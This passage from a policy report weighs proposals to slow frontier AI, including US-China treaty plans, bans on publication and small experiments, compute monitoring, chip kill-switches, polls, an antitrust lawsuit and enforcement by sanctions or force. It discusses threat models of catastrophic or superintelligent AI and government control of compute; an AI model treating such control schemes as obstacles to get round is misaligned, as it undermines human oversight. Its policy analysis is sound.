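Governments would mainly lose secrecy. AI Frontiers describes inspectors who work alongside a company's staff, question them and examine hardware and research projects. Under a treaty, some of these inspectors would come from a rival country. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of Plan A, points out that each side would have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying, however good the instruments were. The United States would also lose its lead, because Chinese companies could catch up while American ones waited at the limit.

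### Scientists, open-source developers and smaller countries

Most of the people a publication ban would burden are not building the leading models. It would slow followers much more than the leading laboratory, and nearly every country outside the United States and China is a follower.

The AI Futures Project wants almost the opposite of a publication ban. Its Plan A would require companies to publish the research behind their models, so that anyone with as much compute could build something comparable. According to Alexander, the project expects that under this policy about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading laboratory's compute by 2035. A publication ban would make it much harder for companies outside the leading group to keep up.

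Plan A would still ban new open-weight models after 2030, which Alexander calls a real loss of freedom. The loss may be small, because recent open models cost more than $100 million to train and companies may not give away models that cost $10 billion. He also worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban on open models without the duty to publish research.

Under a publication ban, safety researchers outside the companies would lose much of what they study. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), another critique of Plan A, supports the duty to publish, arguing that people cannot work out how to respond to AI without open research that others can repeat. A government could exempt safety papers from the ban, but a paper that explains why a model makes mistakes may also help somebody build a better one. American courts might strike down much of the ban anyway.

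### Anyone who might run an experiment

A ban on small experiments could restrict what people do on their home computers. *Article VIII*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book by two MIRI leaders, includes training methods designed for consumer hardware in its list of restricted research. A student who found a faster way to train models on a gaming computer might have to stop or get official permission to continue.

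The authorities would have to watch people instead of experiments, so researchers, most of whom would be doing nothing wrong, would have to put up with interviews, monitoring software and colleagues who could earn a reward for reporting them.

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published by If Anyone Builds It, suggests that governments could also pay AI researchers to work on something else. Paying 5,000 technical staff $1 million a year each would cost a government $5 billion a year, about the price of 160,000 H100s. That is affordable, but it would work only for a small group whose members the government could identify, because nobody could pay every software engineer or student who might have a good idea.

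### Is it worth restricting research?

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea. They say they are describing what a halt would require, not advocating one. Their main reason for restricting research is that better methods would eventually let ordinary consumer computers train a dangerous model. Governments would then have to monitor everybody's computers, which may be impossible and which Scher and colleagues consider "certainly not morally desirable". They would rather restrict a few thousand specialists now.

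They also fear discoveries that come with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need very few chips.

The argument about home computers holds only if the research ban works. If research continued in secret despite the ban, governments might end up monitoring both the specialists and everyone else's computers.

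Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse a system for tracking researchers and monitoring chips, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built an obedient superintelligence, they say, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts publication of nuclear research. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, public reporting and control shared between several countries. Shared control would probably do more to protect governments from each other than to protect researchers from their own government.

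This reply will also persuade only people who think superintelligence could arrive soon. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the loudest objection to that plan was that superintelligence won't arrive soon, so nobody should make large sacrifices to slow it down.

The civil-liberties objection in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* applies even if AI becomes extremely powerful. If people use AI to run businesses and political campaigns, a government that can read everything passing through the chips can read nearly everything important. Plan A would let some consumer services keep no record of conversations, but it caps these at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, one millionth of the 100 billion cap for services without that protection. The critic also sees nothing in the plan that would stop governments from dropping the privacy rules later.

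One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work with much more private computing and without the ban on open models. He thought surveillance would be an even greater danger under most of the alternatives. Inspectors could use network taps that record only hashes, but a government that wanted to read the text could replace those taps. Writers in Lawfare who see value in controlling chips also warn that such controls can infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes.

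Alexander answers that companies already monitor people's conversations with AI. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a user who killed eight people in Canada months later. But that user was talking to a commercial service. To enforce a small-experiment ban, the authorities would also have to look for people working on their own machines.

### Slowing the leaders, or preparing everyone else

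The AI Futures Project's proposal would put most of the burden on the leading companies and hardly affect universities and hobbyists. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could make these companies slow down almost immediately, starting with a temporary pause during which they used all their compute to serve customers. The government could then require them to devote minimum shares of their compute to customers and safety research.

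Lifland and colleagues would ideally replace these rules with a limit on risk, which independent assessors would enforce. A company could then move faster when it had good evidence that its work was safe. They admit that judgements of risk are subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could misuse the system.

Their example is a limit of 1 per cent a month on existential risk, meaning the risk of a catastrophe that kills humanity or permanently ruins its future. A company that stayed at the limit for a year would run a risk of about 11 per cent, which is higher than the 10 per cent chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable.

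In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) place much less weight on slowing AI. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, but they think the pace at which people and organisations change will determine how fast AI transforms society. They therefore want to reform institutions and make society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. They accept that slowing down can buy valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

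They are also testing how close AI is to automating its own development. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. This is evidence against fully automated research, but agents that can't write a good paper alone can still speed up a company's work, as they already do at Anthropic.

Building resilience would avoid most of the costs of a ban, but Scher and colleagues doubt it would be enough. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper than defending against them. In other cases, attackers may get a new capability before defenders are ready. The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found partly support both views, since organisations can replace vulnerable encryption but need time to do it.

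### Who wants a ban?

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Of those polled, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent thought it was developing too fast, as did 54 per cent of Republicans.

Many voters would therefore sympathize with a politician who promised to slow AI down. But AP-NORC did not report asking about a ban on training runs, publication or small experiments. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) also report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about half of adults thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. Some of these people might turn against a ban once they heard its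 drawbacks.

People also want a slowdown for different reasons. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, describes friends who know little about AI safety but fear for people's jobs. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was self-driving trucks. The three bans might not help him, because they restrict how developers improve AI but leave people free to use existing AI. The MIRI draft treaty explicitly allows self-driving cars.

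Trust is another problem. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Someone could want AI to slow down but not want either party's officials to inspect researchers' computers.

Support inside the companies is also less specific than it first appears. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes their July open letter as a request to slow AI development. In the letter itself, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down but did not ask anyone to use it yet.

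The signatories of the shared statement included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Some went further in personal comments, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race. But the statement did not mention limits on publication or small experiments, and many of the signatories might oppose such limits.

In September, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down, which they say would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that most of the coordination allegedly took place on 12 September. Amodei published an essay that day calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs also cite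 the employees' letter as a sign that the coordination began earlier.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not oppose companies asking the government for regulation. The case therefore does not challenge a legal ban. If anything, it gives companies that want to slow down together a reason to prefer a law, which would bind them all without a private agreement.

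### What have the United States and China agreed?

President Trump has resisted slowing AI because he fears China would gain an advantage. Even so, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for his September meeting with President Xi. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged the two countries to use the meeting to start securing more time for safety work. After the meeting, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios.

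The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China, in its account, referred to keeping AI under human control. Both governments could keep those promises without limiting any training runs, and neither has publicly offered to admit the other's inspectors.

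Specialists have gone further than their governments in discussing verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by experts from both countries and elsewhere, examines what cooperation on verification could achieve. It shows that American and Chinese experts can discuss the subject in detail, but they do not speak for either government.

Commentators also disagree about what China would accept. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary, written before the presidents met in Beijing, rated China's willingness to make and keep strong safety commitments as low. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to hold China back to get a mutual deal. A fixed limit on training might suit China better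 than the present race because it would let Chinese companies catch up, but that would also make the limit harder to sell in Washington.

### What would happen after a breach?

A government could fine a company on its own territory, prosecute its directors, cut off its electricity or take its chips. Losing the chips would usually hurt the company most. The chips at a site with 20,000 H100s are worth about 600 times the largest fine for a violation of California's AI law. Under Plan A, chips would eventually have software that let either the United States or China halt them at any time.

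A small country that allowed forbidden training would also have a lot to lose. Scher and colleagues list sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment as possible penalties. The treaty commentary from If Anyone Builds It adds that countries outside the agreement could lose the right to rent chips over the internet or use other countries' AI models. These penalties would work best on countries that could not make their own chips.

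The United States and China would be much harder to punish. Each would have a veto under the MIRI draft treaty, and either could respond to sanctions with its own. Sanctions might also be too slow, because a site the size of Colossus 2 could finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in less than 11 days if it used all its chips.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could break out of their proposed treaty quickly because it lets existing chips remain in use. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need ten years or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version partly because governments would be more likely to accept it.

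The remaining option is force. The treaty would gather chips in known places, and *If Anyone Builds It* notes that this would make them easier to destroy if a country kept breaking the rules. *Plan A* goes further and would leave each country able to destroy the other's AI chips, knowing that the other would retaliate.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that this threat would work as nuclear deterrence does. Radar can detect a missile launch, but judging whether a training method is dangerous would depend on experts, who often disagree. A country might also attack for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for example because its rival's economy depended more on AI chips. And Plan A has no procedure for settling a dispute before it leads to an attack. In Plan A's own account of a disagreement in 2031, the American president telephones Xi and they shout, bargain and threaten until Xi gives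 way. A Plan A author replied that even this would be better than the present situation and invited suggestions for a better procedure.

One major power could openly break the ban and escape serious punishment if the other thought retaliation would do more harm than the breach. The United States has responded even to large-scale chip smuggling to China mainly by prosecuting sellers and tightening its rules. But smuggling breaks American law, whereas breaking a treaty that China had signed would at least give other countries grounds to object.

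*If Anyone Builds It* relies heavily on leaders sharing MIRI's view of the danger. A government that expected superintelligence to kill its own people would have little reason to build it and good reason to stop anyone else from doing so, but one that saw it as a way to win a war might accept sanctions in order to build it.

Sanctions and force are plausible responses only to a large training run. A government is unlikely to bomb a data centre over an experiment on eight chips, or to impose sanctions on a country because one of its universities published a paper. Punishment for those breaches would depend on the researcher's own government, which might welcome the result.
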